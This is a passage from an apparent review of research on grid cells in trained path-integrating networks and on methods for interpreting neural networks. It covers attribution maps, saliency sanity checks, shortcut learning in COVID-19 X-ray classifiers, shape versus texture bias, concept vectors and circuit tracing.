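- Grid cells belong to groups called modules. All the cells in a module have the same lattice, shifted sideways but not rotated.
- One animal has a handful of modules with different lattices.
- Nearby neurons called conjunctive cells also fire on a lattice, but only when the animal is heading in a particular direction.

Most researchers think grid cells serve path integration, working out your position from your own movements. Someone who walks 3 metres east and 4 metres north in the dark can tell that the starting point is 5 metres away. A computer would add each movement to a stored position, but a brain has to turn the activity pattern for one position, r(x), into the pattern for the next, r(x + Δx).

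A simplified corridor with 60 positions shows why modules help. With one neuron for each position, as in an idealized set of place cells, the animal needs 60 neurons. It could instead use three modules of 3, 4 and 5 neurons, with one neuron active in each. If the neurons in each module are numbered from 0, the active neuron moves on by one at each step and returns to 0 after the last. At position 17 the active neurons are 2, 1 and 2, and at position 18 they are 0, 2 and 3. Every position has its own combination, so 12 neurons are enough, and the rule for taking a step is the same everywhere. Neurons with randomly scattered firing spots could also give each position its own combination, but the brain would have to learn the step from each combination to the next separately.

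In the continuous attractor model, the leading account of how neurons do this, connections within a module sustain a single bump of activity. Each grid cell excites conjunctive cells with the same lattice. These send signals back to grid cells whose lattices are shifted in the conjunctive cells' preferred direction. When the animal heads east, the conjunctive cells that prefer east are the most active and push the bump east. Dorrell and Whittington report that connections estimated from spike timing match this shifted arrangement.

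They also cite an experiment in which removing one type of receptor from this part of the brain in mice disrupted the grid cells, left other spatial neurons intact and impaired path integration. Dorrell and Whittington consider the behavioural evidence specific and strong. *A unified theory for the computational and mechanistic origins of grid cells* (Sorscher, Mel and colleagues, 2023) cites the same experiment but describes the direct evidence as limited, because it is hard to separate grid cells cleanly from the neurons around them.

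### Networks that learned grid-like maps

Attractor models can't tell us whether grids are a natural solution to path integration, because people choose the connections to produce grids. Cueva and Wei (2018), in *Emergence of Grid-like Representations by Training Recurrent Neural Networks*, let training choose the connections instead. In a recurrent network, the units' activity at one moment feeds into their activity at the next:

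h_t = g(W h_{t−1} + U v_t + c)

v_t is the current movement, W holds the connections among the units, and U holds the connections from the input. Cueva and Wei used 100 units and a slightly different version of this formula, in which the units' activity changes smoothly over time. The network received an animal's simulated speed and direction for 500 time steps and was trained to output the animal's x and y coordinates. Training also penalized high activity and large input and output weights.

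Cueva and Wei then averaged each unit's activity at every location to make a rate map, as neuroscientists do for neurons. Some units had grid-like maps. Others responded along a wall, as border cells in the brain do, or in parallel bands. The border responses appeared early in training and the grid-like ones later. This roughly matches the order in young rats, where border cells are present at about two weeks and grid cells mature at about four.

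In a square arena, however, the network's grids were usually rectangular, whereas a rat's grid cells often keep their triangular lattice in a square box. Cueva and Wei noted that laboratory rats had presumably experienced other environments, and suggested raising rats in a single square environment to see whether their grids became square.

In the same year, Andrea Banino and colleagues trained a larger network, whose recurrent part fed an additional layer of units, to reproduce the activity of simulated place cells. They reported hexagonal patterns in the additional layer and wrote that grid-like representations "emerge in a generic network trained to path integrate". Sorscher and colleagues later found that the units in this layer scored no higher than blurred random noise on the usual measure of hexagonal symmetry. The network also failed outside its training arena. When the simulated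 animal walked past where a wall had been removed, the units' activity usually stayed at its value for the boundary.

Sorscher and colleagues got much more convincing grids from a simpler network. They used rectified linear units, so that activity could not be negative, and penalized large recurrent weights, which helped the network keep tracking beyond the walls. The dispute came to focus on the shape of their target place cells, which had a peak of activity at one location and a ring of suppression around it, known as a centre-surround shape.

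### How the shape of the target produces a grid

Sorscher and colleagues' theory treats a rate map as a sum of waves. A band pattern is one wave, a square grid can be the sum of two waves at right angles, and a hexagonal grid is the sum of three waves with the same spacing and directions 60 degrees apart. According to the theory, the network favours the waves that are strongest in the correlations among its targets.

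The calculation is short for a one-dimensional target. Take a central peak of width 1 and height a, minus a broader bump of width 2 and height b:

f(x) = a exp(−x²/2) − b exp(−x²/8)

Apart from a constant factor, the strength in the correlations of a wave with frequency k is

S(k) = (a exp(−k²/2) − 2b exp(−2k²))²

Activity at frequency 0 is the same everywhere, so a repeating pattern should dominate only if S is largest at a nonzero frequency.

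| Target | Strength at frequency 0 | Strongest wave at a higher frequency | What should win |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peak only (a = 1, b = 0) | 1 | None | No repeating pattern |
| Peak and surround of equal height (a = 1, b = 1) | 1 | 0.14, at k = 1.18 | No repeating pattern |
| Peak and surround of equal total (a = 1, b = 0.5) | 0 | 0.22, at k = 0.96 | Waves with a spacing of about 6.5 |

The spacing in the last row is 2π/0.96 times the width of the central peak, so doubling the width of the target would double the spacing of the grid.

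In two dimensions, waves of the favoured spacing can point in any direction, and the limit on negative activity helps to select three directions 60 degrees apart. Two perpendicular waves of height 1 add up to values between −2 and 2, while three waves 60 degrees apart can range from −1.5 to 3. The higher peaks and shallower troughs suit units whose activity cannot go below zero.

This calculation does not involve movement. Sorscher and colleagues found hexagonal grids in a feedforward network that received place-cell activity and never tracked position. They saw this as a sign of their theory's generality, but it also suggests that a hexagonal map alone is weak evidence of path integration.

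### More than 11,000 networks

In *No Free Lunch from Deep Learning in Neuroscience*, Schaeffer, Khona and Fiete (2022) asked how likely a network that learns path integration is to develop grid-like units. They trained more than 11,000 networks in a simulated arena of 2.2 by 2.2 metres, varying the architecture, the nonlinear function, the training algorithm and the form of the target. They counted a network as a path integrator if its error was below 10 centimetres, and as possibly having grid cells if even one unit exceeded a threshold for hexagonal symmetry. They couldn't try every combination, so they concentrated on settings close to those that had produced grids before, which favoured the theory they were testing.

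Most of the networks learned to path-integrate, but few developed grid-like units. Centre-surround targets produced grids within a narrow range of shapes, while coordinates and simple bumps did not produce them. Schaeffer and colleagues searched densely where the theory predicted grids for one family of centre-surround targets, and one run out of 1,086 did better than the standard successful target. Two more runs that changed only the random seed produced poor grids.

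They also noticed that the earlier papers described a surround of the same height as the central peak, but the accompanying code rescaled the two to have the same total. This difference is important because networks trained on the published description did not develop grids, as the table shows.

Unlike these targets, real place cells also vary in size, many fire in several places, and they have no ring of suppression. When Schaeffer and colleagues gave the targets varied sizes and several firing spots, the networks tracked position just as accurately, but the grids disappeared. Even the networks that developed grids nearly always had a single module, with a spacing fixed by the width of the target. Researchers therefore set the spacing when they choose the width, so it isn't a prediction of the model.

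Yet one of these models had scored extremely well on linear predictivity. In 2021 Aran Nayebi and colleagues found that networks of this kind explained activity in the mouse's medial entorhinal cortex almost as well as other mice did. Schaeffer and colleagues suggested that the networks might simply offer the regression more varied activity to work with. They measured this with the participation ratio,

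(Σ_r λ_r)² / Σ_r λ_r²

where λ_r is the variance along the r-th of the layer's main directions of activity. Four equally important directions give a ratio of 4, while a layer with 97 percent of its variance in one direction and 1 percent in each of three others gives about 1.06. Networks with higher ratios had higher prediction scores. Schaeffer and colleagues warned that this correlation was not yet strong evidence, but two other groups found a similar relationship, one in monkey vision and one in human hearing.

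The paper's title refers to the more general argument that many training objectives can lead to the same representation, so finding grid cells does not identify the objective that shaped them. An objective can also have many solutions, so a network trained on the right objective may still not reach the solution the brain uses.

### What the two sides disagree about

Sorscher, Mel and colleagues replied in *When and why grid cells appear or not in trained path integrators* (2022) that the new results agreed with their theory, because grids appeared robustly in exactly the conditions where the theory predicted them and not in others.

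Schaeffer, Khona and colleagues (2023), in *Disentangling Fact from Grid Cell Fiction in Trained Deep Path Integrators*, answered that this largely conceded their point. A theory of the waves in a training target, they argued, is not a theory of path integration. They also disputed how well the theory worked even on its own terms:

- The reply had shown grids for target widths of 11 to 13 centimetres. Over the original range of 8 to 20 centimetres, the grids still came and went, including in networks as large as the reply's.
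- Rectified units increased hexagonal symmetry, but the same networks also contained square grids, although the theory says that the limit on negative activity should favour hexagonal ones.
- New code from the defenders did produce square grids from simple bump-shaped targets. It relied on switching off half of the units in one layer at random during training. With less of this, the grids vanished and path integration remained good.

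Schaeffer, Khona and colleagues (2023) concluded in *Testing Assumptions Underlying a Unified Theory for the Origin of Grid Cells* that grid cells in the brain probably have a different origin from those in trained networks.

Some of the disagreement is about emphasis. Sorscher and colleagues state in their 2023 paper that centre-surround outputs are essential, but they mention only path integration and non-negative activity in its list of highlights. Dorrell and Whittington think the sensitivity to settings is interesting but not fatal to the theory, since the brain could simply use the settings that work. They consider the shape of the target a more serious problem, because a plain bump fits place cells better than a centre-surround shape does. That ranking seems right. A narrow range of successful settings could even be a useful prediction if neuroscientists found that the brain's settings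 fall within it, but so far they have not found the centre-surround place cells that the theory needs.

### What path integration adds

Path integration is still relevant to grids. Dorrell and Whittington compare models that only have to encode positions with models that must also update them. Encoding alone can produce hexagonal maps, but the lattices fall into two groups rotated by about 30 degrees from each other, which neuroscientists do not see in animals. When the same models must also path-integrate, the lattices line up and form a proper module.

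Aligned lattices encode position inefficiently. A grid cell cannot distinguish two places one lattice spacing apart, and if every cell in the module has the same lattice, the whole module cannot distinguish them either. Rotating some of the lattices would help, but the simple rule for taking a step would then no longer work. Alignment is therefore a better sign of path integration than the hexagonal shape.

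Getting several modules requires another ingredient. Many models reward a code for making the patterns for different positions as distinct as possible, and they continue to reward it for separating pairs that are already easy to tell apart. Dorrell and Whittington's own alternative penalizes each pair of positions by

exp(−‖r(x) − r(x′)‖² / 2σ²)

If the distance between two patterns increases from 0 to σ, the penalty drops from 1 to 0.61. An increase from 3σ to 4σ saves only about 0.01, so the code does better by working on pairs that it still confuses. They call this a nonlinear objective. With limited numbers of neurons, the best codes are as follows:

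| | Linear objective | Nonlinear objective |
|---|---|---|
| Encode position only | Place cells with one firing spot | Place cells with several scattered spots |
| Encode position and path-integrate | One module of grid cells | Several modules of grid cells |

With plenty of neurons, ordinary place cells are the best code in all four cases. The table comes from optimizing codes directly, without training a recurrent network. Dorrell and Whittington, who wrote the review, also helped to develop the nonlinear objective. But in 2023 Schaeffer, who had criticized the earlier networks, worked with a different group of colleagues and used the same objective to train a network that developed several aligned modules. Dorrell and Whittington conclude that networks robustly learn grid cells if they must path-integrate, encode position well and respect biological limits such as low, non-negative activity.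 They add that nobody yet knows exactly which constraints are necessary.

### Grid units that do not do the integrating

The evidence so far concerns when grid-like units appear, not whether a network uses them to track position. Dorrell and Whittington describe work by Vemund Schøyen, Markus Pettersen and their colleagues on standard recurrent networks that had learned both path integration and grid-like units. Surprisingly, the networks could path-integrate without the grid units. Units with band-like maps seemed to perform the path integration instead.

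Tianhao Chu and colleagues explained in 2025 that the networks effectively split the two-dimensional problem into two one-dimensional ones, with a population of band-like units tracking movement along each direction. The grid-like units then build their maps from the bands, because the training objective specifically rewards such maps.

A stripped-down version makes the order of events clear. Let k₁ and k₂ be two vectors of equal length, 120 degrees apart, and let the network store only the animal's position within each set of bands:

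φ₁ = k₁·x and φ₂ = k₂·x

When the animal moves by Δx, the network adds k₁·Δx to φ₁ and k₂·Δx to φ₂, and the path integration is finished. A further unit can now compute

max(0, cos φ₁ + cos φ₂ + cos(φ₁ + φ₂))

The three terms are waves with equal spacing and axes 60 degrees apart, so this unit has a hexagonal rate map. If we delete the unit, φ₁ and φ₂ continue to update exactly as before. The unit looks like a grid cell and accurately maps the animal's position, but it only reads out a calculation that other units perform.

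In the attractor model of the brain, by contrast, the grid cells hold the estimate of position, and the conjunctive cells could not update it without them. No one has yet reported a network trained in this way that path-integrates with conjunctive grid cells. The models that produce several modules cannot show this mechanism, because their recurrent weights change with each movement and no units represent the movement separately. Dorrell and Whittington regard the difference between trained networks and the brain as an open puzzle.

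Like a successful probe, a rate map doesn't show whether the network uses the information, and two units with identical maps can have quite different functions. Cueva and Wei's network contained band-like units in 2018, but the grid-like units got most of the attention because neuroscientists were hoping to find them.

The mouse experiment suggests that grid cells do contribute to path integration in the brain, although removing a receptor from a whole region might affect more than the grid cells. The network result shouldn't be taken as evidence that they don't. It shows only that we can't conclude that a network uses its grid units to path-integrate just because it has them and can path-integrate.

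### Why good predictions may not test a hypothesis

Jeffrey Bowers and colleagues made a similar complaint in *Deep problems with neural network models of human vision* (2023). Researchers often called deep networks the best available models of human object recognition because they predicted brain responses and human errors better than other models did on benchmarks such as Brain-Score. Bowers and colleagues objected that their images don't test any specific hypothesis about how vision works. As in the example of the ripe red apples, a network can predict a brain area's responses from features that the area doesn't use.

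They recommended the usual method of experimental psychology, which is to change one factor while holding others fixed and see whether people and models react the same way. They argued that the networks failed many such experiments.

One example is a visual effect called uncrowding. People judge whether the lower of two short vertical lines is slightly to the left or right of the upper one. The task gets harder when a square surrounds the lines, but adding a row of squares on either side can make it easier again, apparently because people see the row as one group and the lines as separate. Standard convolutional networks do not show this recovery. A theory in which each stage only pools information from nearby parts of the image would not predict it either, so the failure points to something specific that the networks lack.

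As another example, people who have learned a set of unfamiliar shapes are very sensitive to changes in the relations between their parts, such as a line moving from above another to below it. They are more tolerant of changes that move the parts but preserve those relations, even when more of the image changes. The networks did not share this sensitivity to relations. A photograph dataset would seldom reveal the difference, because the parts of real objects rarely swap places.

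*Behavioral and Brain Sciences* published the paper with many commentaries. Tal Golan and colleagues argued that deep networks are a language for expressing many hypotheses, rather than a single hypothesis. If a network fails to show uncrowding, that refutes only its particular combination of architecture, training data and objective, and researchers can try another. James DiCarlo and colleagues stressed the value of models that accept any image and make a definite prediction. A verbal theory of grouping may explain uncrowding, but it cannot predict how a given neuron will respond to a given photograph. They wanted a common system for evaluating models, to which psychologists could contribute their experiments.

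Both replies are reasonable, but neither fully answers the criticism. If each failure refutes only one network, and there is always another to try, it is hard to say what evidence would count against the general claim that deep networks are good models of vision. Adding experiments to a benchmark helps only if people look at the individual results. A model that scores 0.6 on 49 tests and 0 on uncrowding still averages 0.59, so anyone who looks only at the average will miss the most informative result.

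In their response, Bowers and colleagues agreed that deep networks would be important for modelling vision, and noted that nearly everyone accepted that psychological experiments were needed. They still disagreed about what models are for and how to judge whether a model matches people. They also thought hype was encouraging claims the evidence did not support.

### What would count as a severe test?

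Bowers and several of the same colleagues state the requirement more generally in another 2023 paper, *On the importance of severely testing deep learning models of cognition*. The idea of a severe test comes from the philosopher Deborah Mayo. Passing a test supports a claim only if the claim would probably have failed the test if it were false.

Some invented numbers show how much a test's severity matters. Suppose a hypothesis has a 50 percent chance of being true, and a true hypothesis passes a certain test 95 percent of the time. If false hypotheses pass 90 percent of the time, a pass raises the probability only to 51 percent. If they pass 10 percent of the time, it rises to 90 percent. Mayo does not define severity through probabilities of hypotheses, but the arithmetic illustrates the idea. Networks with millions of adjustable weights are likely to pass many tests for the wrong reasons,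 so severe tests matter more for them than for simple models.

By this standard, removing the grid units is a severe test of the idea that a trained network uses them to integrate its path, and the idea failed that test in the standard networks. A hexagonal rate map is a weaker test because it would look the same if the grid units only read the position from band units.

The attractor model of the brain has a better record. Schaeffer and colleagues point out in their 2022 paper that it made predictions that experiments later confirmed. One was that pairs of grid cells would keep the same relationship to each other across environments and behavioural states. Another was that a module's joint activity would lie on a torus, the surface of a ring doughnut, which few people would have expected without the model. The model predicts this shape because the bump returns to its starting point after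 moving far enough in either of two directions.

The torus is good evidence that a module stores two repeating quantities, but it doesn't show whether the grid cells themselves update them. In the stripped-down network above, φ₁ and φ₂ also return to their starting values, so grid units that only read from the bands would trace out a torus too. Determining whether grid cells do the updating requires evidence about connections and interventions. So far, that evidence consists mainly of the spike-timing estimates and the experiments that disrupt grid cells in mice.

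## Which features of the input does a classification rest on?

A network that labels a photograph "hare" might be responding to the animal's ears or to the grass around it. The label is the same either way, but only a network that uses the ears is likely to recognize a hare on snow. To find out which features the network uses, researchers can calculate how sensitive the output is to each part of the photograph, change the photograph, or change the activity inside the network. Calculating sensitivity takes the least work but gives the weakest evidence.

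### Attribution maps

An attribution method takes a trained network, an image and a class, and produces a map with one number for each pixel or region. The simplest map is the gradient. If S(x) is the network's score for "hare" on image x, then the value for pixel i is

E_i = ∂S/∂x_i

or how fast the score would change if that pixel became slightly brighter. Backpropagation calculates all these values in one pass. Occlusion replaces one region at a time and records how far the score falls:

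O_i = S(x) − S(x with region i replaced)

This takes a separate run for every region, but it measures the result of a real change.

Suppose an image has only two regions, ears with brightness a and grass with brightness b, and the score is S = 3a + b. In one photograph, a = 0.2 and b = 0.9, so the score is 1.5.

| Measure | Ears | Grass |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 3 | 1 |
| Fall in score when the region turns black (0) | 0.6 | 0.9 |
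| Fall in score when the region turns mid-grey (0.5) | −0.9 | 0.4 |

The gradient ranks the ears first, because the score is more sensitive to them. Covering parts of the image with black patches ranks the grass first, because the grass is brighter and there is more of it to remove. Covering the ears with a grey patch raises the score. All of these results are correct, so the ranking depends on which change to the image we consider.

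Both methods can also miss features that back each other up. If the score is whichever is smaller, 1 or a + b, and both regions have brightness 1, then the gradient is 0 for both and covering either one with black changes nothing. Covering both takes the score from 1 to 0. Integrated gradients, a popular method from 2017, deals with this by averaging the gradient along a path from a baseline image x̄, often a black one, to the real image:

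IG_i = (x_i − x̄_i) ∫₀¹ ∂S(x̄ + α(x − x̄))/∂x_i dα

In this example, the gradient is 1 over the first half of the path and 0 over the second, so each region gets 0.5. The two values add up to 1, the difference between the scores for the photograph and the baseline. Methods with this property are called complete. SHAP, which averages a feature's effect over many combinations of the other features, is also complete.

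Completeness can force a method to give the same attribution to two networks that respond in opposite ways to a small change in the input. For example, two networks might each have a single input x. The first network's score is x, and the second's rises by 3 per unit until x = 0.5 and then falls by 1 per unit. Both score 0 at x = 0 and 1 at x = 1, so with a baseline of 0, any complete method must give the input an attribution of 1 in both networks at x = 1. But increasing x slightly from 1 raises the first score and lowers the second. The plain gradient distinguishes the two networks, because at x = 1 it is 1 for the first and −1 for the second.

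Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) proved a general version of this in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*. It covers complete methods that also treat each feature on its own when the score is a sum of separate functions of each feature. SHAP and integrated gradients both do this. Someone who uses only such a map to judge whether a network responds to, say, a watermark on an X-ray cannot in general do better than guessing. This is a worst-case result, meaning that any rule for reading the map will fail on some network, but Bilodeau and colleagues also found failures in experiments on eight standard datasets. The gradient is reliable only for very small changes. The researchers advise deciding exactly what you want to know and then running the network repeatedly on suitably altered inputs.

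### Maps from networks with random weights

An attribution map can look convincing without depending on what the network has learned. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues tested for this by randomizing the weights of trained networks layer by layer, starting from the output, and recalculating the maps at each stage. A network with random weights can't recognize a bird, so a map that explained how the trained network recognized one should change when the weights are randomized.

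Gradient maps changed when the network's weights were randomized, and so did maps from Grad-CAM, which weights each channel of the last convolutional layer's activity by its average gradient. But guided backpropagation, a variant of the gradient method that discards negative values at each rectifier on the backward pass, produced nearly the same map even when every weight was random.

With integrated gradients, the signs of the values were scrambled almost as soon as the top layers became random, but the outline of the bird remained visible. The outline remained because the method multiplies an average gradient by the difference between the image and the baseline. With a black baseline, a black background gets a value of 0 and a bright object stands out, whatever the gradient is.

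In another test, Adebayo and colleagues trained networks on randomly shuffled labels until they had memorized more than 95 percent of them. Guided backpropagation still highlighted most of a handwritten digit, although the labels were unrelated to its shape. An edge detector, which uses no trained network, also produced images very similar to some of the saliency maps. A map that highlights the object is therefore poor evidence that the network uses the object to classify the image.

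Later work has accepted the basic idea but questioned what a failure means. In *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Yona and Greenfeld (2021) pointed out that ordinary test images usually contain one central object. Even a random network may respond mainly to that object, so its map could resemble the trained network's map even if the method was sound. They built images from pairs of small photographs, such as an espresso and a baboon, where only the espresso determined the label. Guided backpropagation highlighted only the espresso for the trained network but both photographs for the random one. The evidence is largely example maps judged by eye, which Adebayo and colleagues had warned against, but the experimenters did know which photograph determined the label.

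Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, found a problem with using the randomization test to rank methods. Two maps of pure noise never resemble each other, so noise gets an excellent score, but a good map should partly survive when the upper layers are randomized. If a network's early layers do not respond to the surface of a lake, the layers above cannot use the lake, and its attribution should be near 0 whether those layers are trained or random. When Binder and colleagues covered regions with blurred patches, guided backpropagation predicted the effect on the output better than the gradient or integrated gradients did, despite failing the randomization test.

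The test is still useful for rejecting methods whose maps don't depend on the network, but passing it proves little. *Playing the network backward* (2026) repeated it on newer methods and again found gradient and Grad-CAM maps among the most sensitive to the weights of convolutional networks. The paper adds that sensitive maps are not necessarily faithful, meaning they may not reflect what the network uses.

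### Checking a map by deleting pixels

A more direct check is to remove the pixels that a map ranks highest and see how quickly the score falls. This deletion test has the same weakness as occlusion, because something has to replace the missing pixels. In *Back to the Baseline*, Picard, Boissin and colleagues (2025) used this test on more than 15 attribution methods with a ResNet-50, over 2,000 images and several kinds of replacement, including noise, a constant value and shuffled pixels. The ranking of the methods depended heavily on the replacement.

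Which map is best depends on how the experimenter alters the pixels to test it. This has been proved even for a score that is just a weighted sum of the pixels. Occlusion, integrated gradients and similar methods give the best maps when the experimenter replaces pixels with zeros, because zeroing a pixel removes its weight times its brightness from the score. The plain gradient is best when the experimenter adds random noise, because the noise changes the score in proportion to the weight alone.

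The reverse test, insertion, starts from a blank image and restores the most important pixels first. Its rankings were more stable, but 80 percent of the score came from images very unlike the network's training images. Picard and colleagues found that replacements that removed more information also tended to produce stranger images. For most replacements, the network made confident predictions even when the replacement filled the whole image. Their own replacement, an image designed to produce zero activity in the layer before the output, improves the trade-off between removing information and avoiding strange images.

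Other checks can be too easy to pass. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) notes that some studies measure faithfulness by checking whether the attributions add up to the change in the output. Complete methods pass this test automatically, including in cases like the two one-input networks above.

### A shortcut in chest X-rays

Attribution maps are more useful for suggesting a feature to test. Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, several groups reported networks that detected the disease accurately from chest X-rays. In *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal* (2020), DeGrave, Janizek and Lee trained similar networks and investigated which image features the networks used.

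In the training data, the 408 COVID-19 images came from figures in scientific publications and other online sources, while the 112,120 negative images came from one American hospital. Any consistent difference between these sources, even in how they labelled the pictures, perfectly predicted the diagnosis, so a network could use it as a shortcut.

The networks performed very well on new images from the same sources, but lost half of their predictive performance on images from hospitals in the Valencia region of Spain. Researchers usually measure performance on this task by the area under the ROC curve, the probability that a network gives a random positive case a higher score than a random negative one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1, so losing half of the advantage over guessing would take a nearly perfect network to about 0.75. Training on the Spanish images and testing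 on the original ones also produced a large drop, even though the Spanish positive and negative images came from the same region.

The network's size did not cause this drop, because simpler models, including a logistic regression, did no better on the outside images. To check whether more obvious disease in the published images explained the drop, the researchers counted Spanish images as positive only if a radiologist had noted signs of COVID-19, but it remained.

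Attribution maps sometimes highlighted the lungs, but they also highlighted the edges of the image and the laterality markers, the small letters that show the patient's left or right side. The style of these markers differed between sources. DeGrave and colleagues swapped the markers between a positive and a negative image. A marker typical of positive images raised the predicted odds of COVID-19, and one typical of negative images lowered them. Swapping random patches of the same size had a significantly smaller effect. Moving the collarbone region to the top border of an image also raised the predicted odds, probably because patients were positioned differently in the two sources.

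The swaps are much better evidence than the maps because they changed one feature and included a control. But the swaps don't show how much of the networks' performance came from the markers. DeGrave and colleagues also trained generative networks to make negative images look positive and vice versa. These networks altered the markers and borders, but they also changed the lungs in medically sensible ways, so the images contained real signs of disease that a network could learn.

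Testing in another hospital doesn't expose every shortcut. Networks could identify a patient's sex and the direction of the X-ray beam in both collections, and differences in patient position also carried over. If more men than women have COVID-19 in both places, a network can gain accuracy in both by detecting sex. The researchers concluded that only a minority of the performance came from real signs of the disease. That conclusion goes a little beyond their measurements, because they did not calculate how much of the remaining half came from such shortcuts.

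Researchers can also search a dataset for shortcuts before training a diagnostic network on it. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* describes classifiers that test whether a given property separates the positive images from the negative ones. The classifiers detected differences in sharpness and contrast in COVIDx, an early public collection, but not in three collections curated by medical professionals. This result rules out only the properties tested, so a collection with uniform sharpness could still have telltale markers.

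### Texture or shape?

Swapping a marker is fairly simple because it occupies a small part of the image. It is harder to change an object's texture without affecting its shape, and researchers who used different methods to do this reached opposite conclusions.

In 2019 Robert Geirhos and colleagues made images in which shape and texture conflicted, such as the outline of a cat filled with elephant skin. People and networks had to choose among 16 categories. The measure was

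shape bias = shape choices / (shape choices + texture choices)

People chose the shape in about 96 percent of the cases where they chose either the shape or the texture. A ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet did so in about 22 percent. When Geirhos and colleagues trained the same design on images repainted in random artistic styles, which made texture an unreliable clue, the figure rose to about 81 percent. Convolutional networks can therefore learn to favour shape, and much of the preference for texture comes from the training data.

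In 2025 Tom Burgert and colleagues questioned whether this preference shows what networks rely on for normal images. They removed one kind of information at a time, such as shape, texture or colour, and measured how much accuracy people and networks lost. They found that convolutional networks relied mainly on local shape, the form of small parts of an object, and not on texture. Newer architectures and training methods reduced this reliance. Networks for medical images depended more on colour, and those for satellite and aerial images more on texture.

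Both results can be true of the same network. Suppose that texture adds 0.6 to the score of the class it matches, shape adds 0.5, and a score of 0.4 is enough to win if no other class scores higher. When an image combines the shape of one class with the texture of another, the network always chooses the texture's class, so its shape bias is 0. But removing the texture from an ordinary photograph leaves the right class with a score of 0.5, so the network still classifies it correctly.

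The shape bias also leaves out every answer that matches neither cue. A network that chooses the shape for 20 of 100 images and the texture for 30 has a bias of 0.4, and so does one that chooses the shape for 2, the texture for 3 and a wrong answer for the other 95. Removing information avoids this problem, but as with covering pixels, a loss of accuracy may have more than one cause. Smoothing away an animal's fur, for example, may also blur its outline or produce an image unlike anything in training. There is also no sharp boundary between local shape and texture, since fur consists of many small edges. The later experiments are the better guide to what networks need on ordinary images, while the conflict images are more useful for predicting what happens when the cues disagree.

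### Concept vectors

People usually want an explanation in terms of something like stripes or fur, not individual pixels. In 2018 Been Kim and colleagues introduced a method that tests a concept chosen by the user. It requires a trained network, a set of images showing the concept, such as striped patterns, and a set of random images. A linear classifier learns to distinguish the two sets using their activation vectors in one layer. The concept vector v is perpendicular to the classifier's boundary and points towards the striped examples.

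A probe would stop there. Kim and colleagues also calculated whether moving a little way in that direction would raise the score for a class such as "zebra". If h is the layer's activation vector for an image and S(h) is the resulting score, the directional derivative is

D = ∇S(h) · v

For example, if the gradient with respect to two units is (2, −1) and v is (0.6, 0.8), then D = 1.2 − 0.8 = 0.4, so a small step towards "striped" raises the zebra score. If another image has the gradient (0.5, −1), D is −0.5. The concept's final score is the proportion of zebra images with a positive D.

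The concept score improves on a probe. In the exclusive-or network with an extra hidden unit that fed into nothing, a probe could read x₁ perfectly, but the derivative along that unit would be 0. However, the score counts only the signs of derivatives, so 0.001 counts as much as 10. The striped and random images may also differ in more than stripes. If the striped images have higher contrast, the vector may partly represent contrast, and a positive score would not show that stripes matter. Kim and colleagues repeated the procedure with many random sets and compared the results with vectors for meaningless concepts. This guards against chance directions, but not against another feature, such as contrast, that all the striped images share.

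The directional derivative also only predicts the effect of a very small change. Researchers can check such predictions by changing the activity. *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) did this for 116 features from sparse autoencoders, comparing their attributions with the effects of steering, or pushing the model's activity along a feature's direction. With a linear classifier, the importance that SHAP and integrated gradients assigned to a feature correlated at 0.26 with the size of its effect. Their correlation with the direction of the effect was −0.05, indistinguishable from zero. The classifier's weights did better on direction, at 0.41. These attributions therefore gave a rough idea of which internal features mattered, but not of whether strengthening one would raise or lower the output.

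### Tracing a circuit

Researchers use circuit tracing to find the parts of a network that carry information from the input to the answer. A circuit is a set of units or larger components and the connections between them. Researchers choose a task, replace the activity of one part at a time, and keep the parts whose replacement changes the output. They then check whether the circuit gives the same answers as the full network when they remove the rest or replace it with uninformative activity. The usual measure of failure, circuit error, is the share of inputs on which the circuit and the full network give different answers.

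A language model's choice of the next word is also a classification, with one class for each item in its vocabulary. A well-known 2022 study by Kevin Wang and colleagues examined how GPT-2 Small makes this choice when a sentence introduces John and Mary and breaks off after "John gave the drink to". The model should choose "Mary". The researchers found that its choice depends on which name is repeated, and they traced the steps through a circuit of attention heads, which move information from one position in a text to another. Some heads detected that "John" appeared twice, others used this to reduce attention to "John", and a further group copied the remaining name to the output.

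This is more informative than a map that highlights both names, but interventions on internal activity can mislead too. When Wang and colleagues disabled the heads that copied the name, other heads that had done little did much of the copying instead. Testing one head at a time can therefore underestimate its role, just as covering one of two redundant regions did. Replacing activity can also put the network into a state that no real input would produce. A circuit found with sentences about two people may not describe what the model does with other sentences.

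### Is a circuit explanation unique?

The exclusive-or network with 85 perfect circuits was not unusual. Méloux and colleagues also trained networks with two hidden layers of two to five units on various logic functions. The median number of interpreted circuits rose from 38 in the smallest networks to 910,000 in the largest, and no network had exactly one. When they instead started from an algorithm and looked for units that matched its variables, fewer than 2 percent of the networks had a unique match.

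These networks are tiny, but the problem also occurred in a larger one that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones. Its first layers had up to 128 units, far too many for a complete search, so Méloux and colleagues searched only its small final layers. They found 3,209 valid circuits there. Each could be combined with any valid circuit in the earlier layers, so the whole network has at least 3,209 valid circuits if the earlier layers contain one. Nobody has shown that the same happens in large language models or explained why it wouldn't.

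Choosing the simplest circuit does not settle which explanation to accept, because several circuits may be equally simple. It also seems arbitrary to reject a completely different explanation for using one more unit. Méloux and colleagues suggest requiring researchers to account for the parts they leave out as well as those they include.

The lack of a unique circuit can leave the intermediate steps uncertain without casting doubt on which input features affect the answer. All 85 exclusive-or circuits depend on both inputs, because no correct circuit can ignore either. Similarly, the marker swaps show that the X-ray networks responded to laterality markers, whichever circuit carried the information.

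Another approach tests whether two networks share an interpretation without specifying what it is. Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, count two interpretations as equivalent if every network that implements one also implements the other. Nobody can list all those networks, so Sun and Toneva sample them by altering parts of each network outside its circuit. They then check whether a network's internal representations are closer to those of its own altered version or to those of the other network. If the altered version is closer only about half the time, the two networks probably share an interpretation. The score, called congruity, is then near 1, and it falls to 0 if the altered version is always closer.

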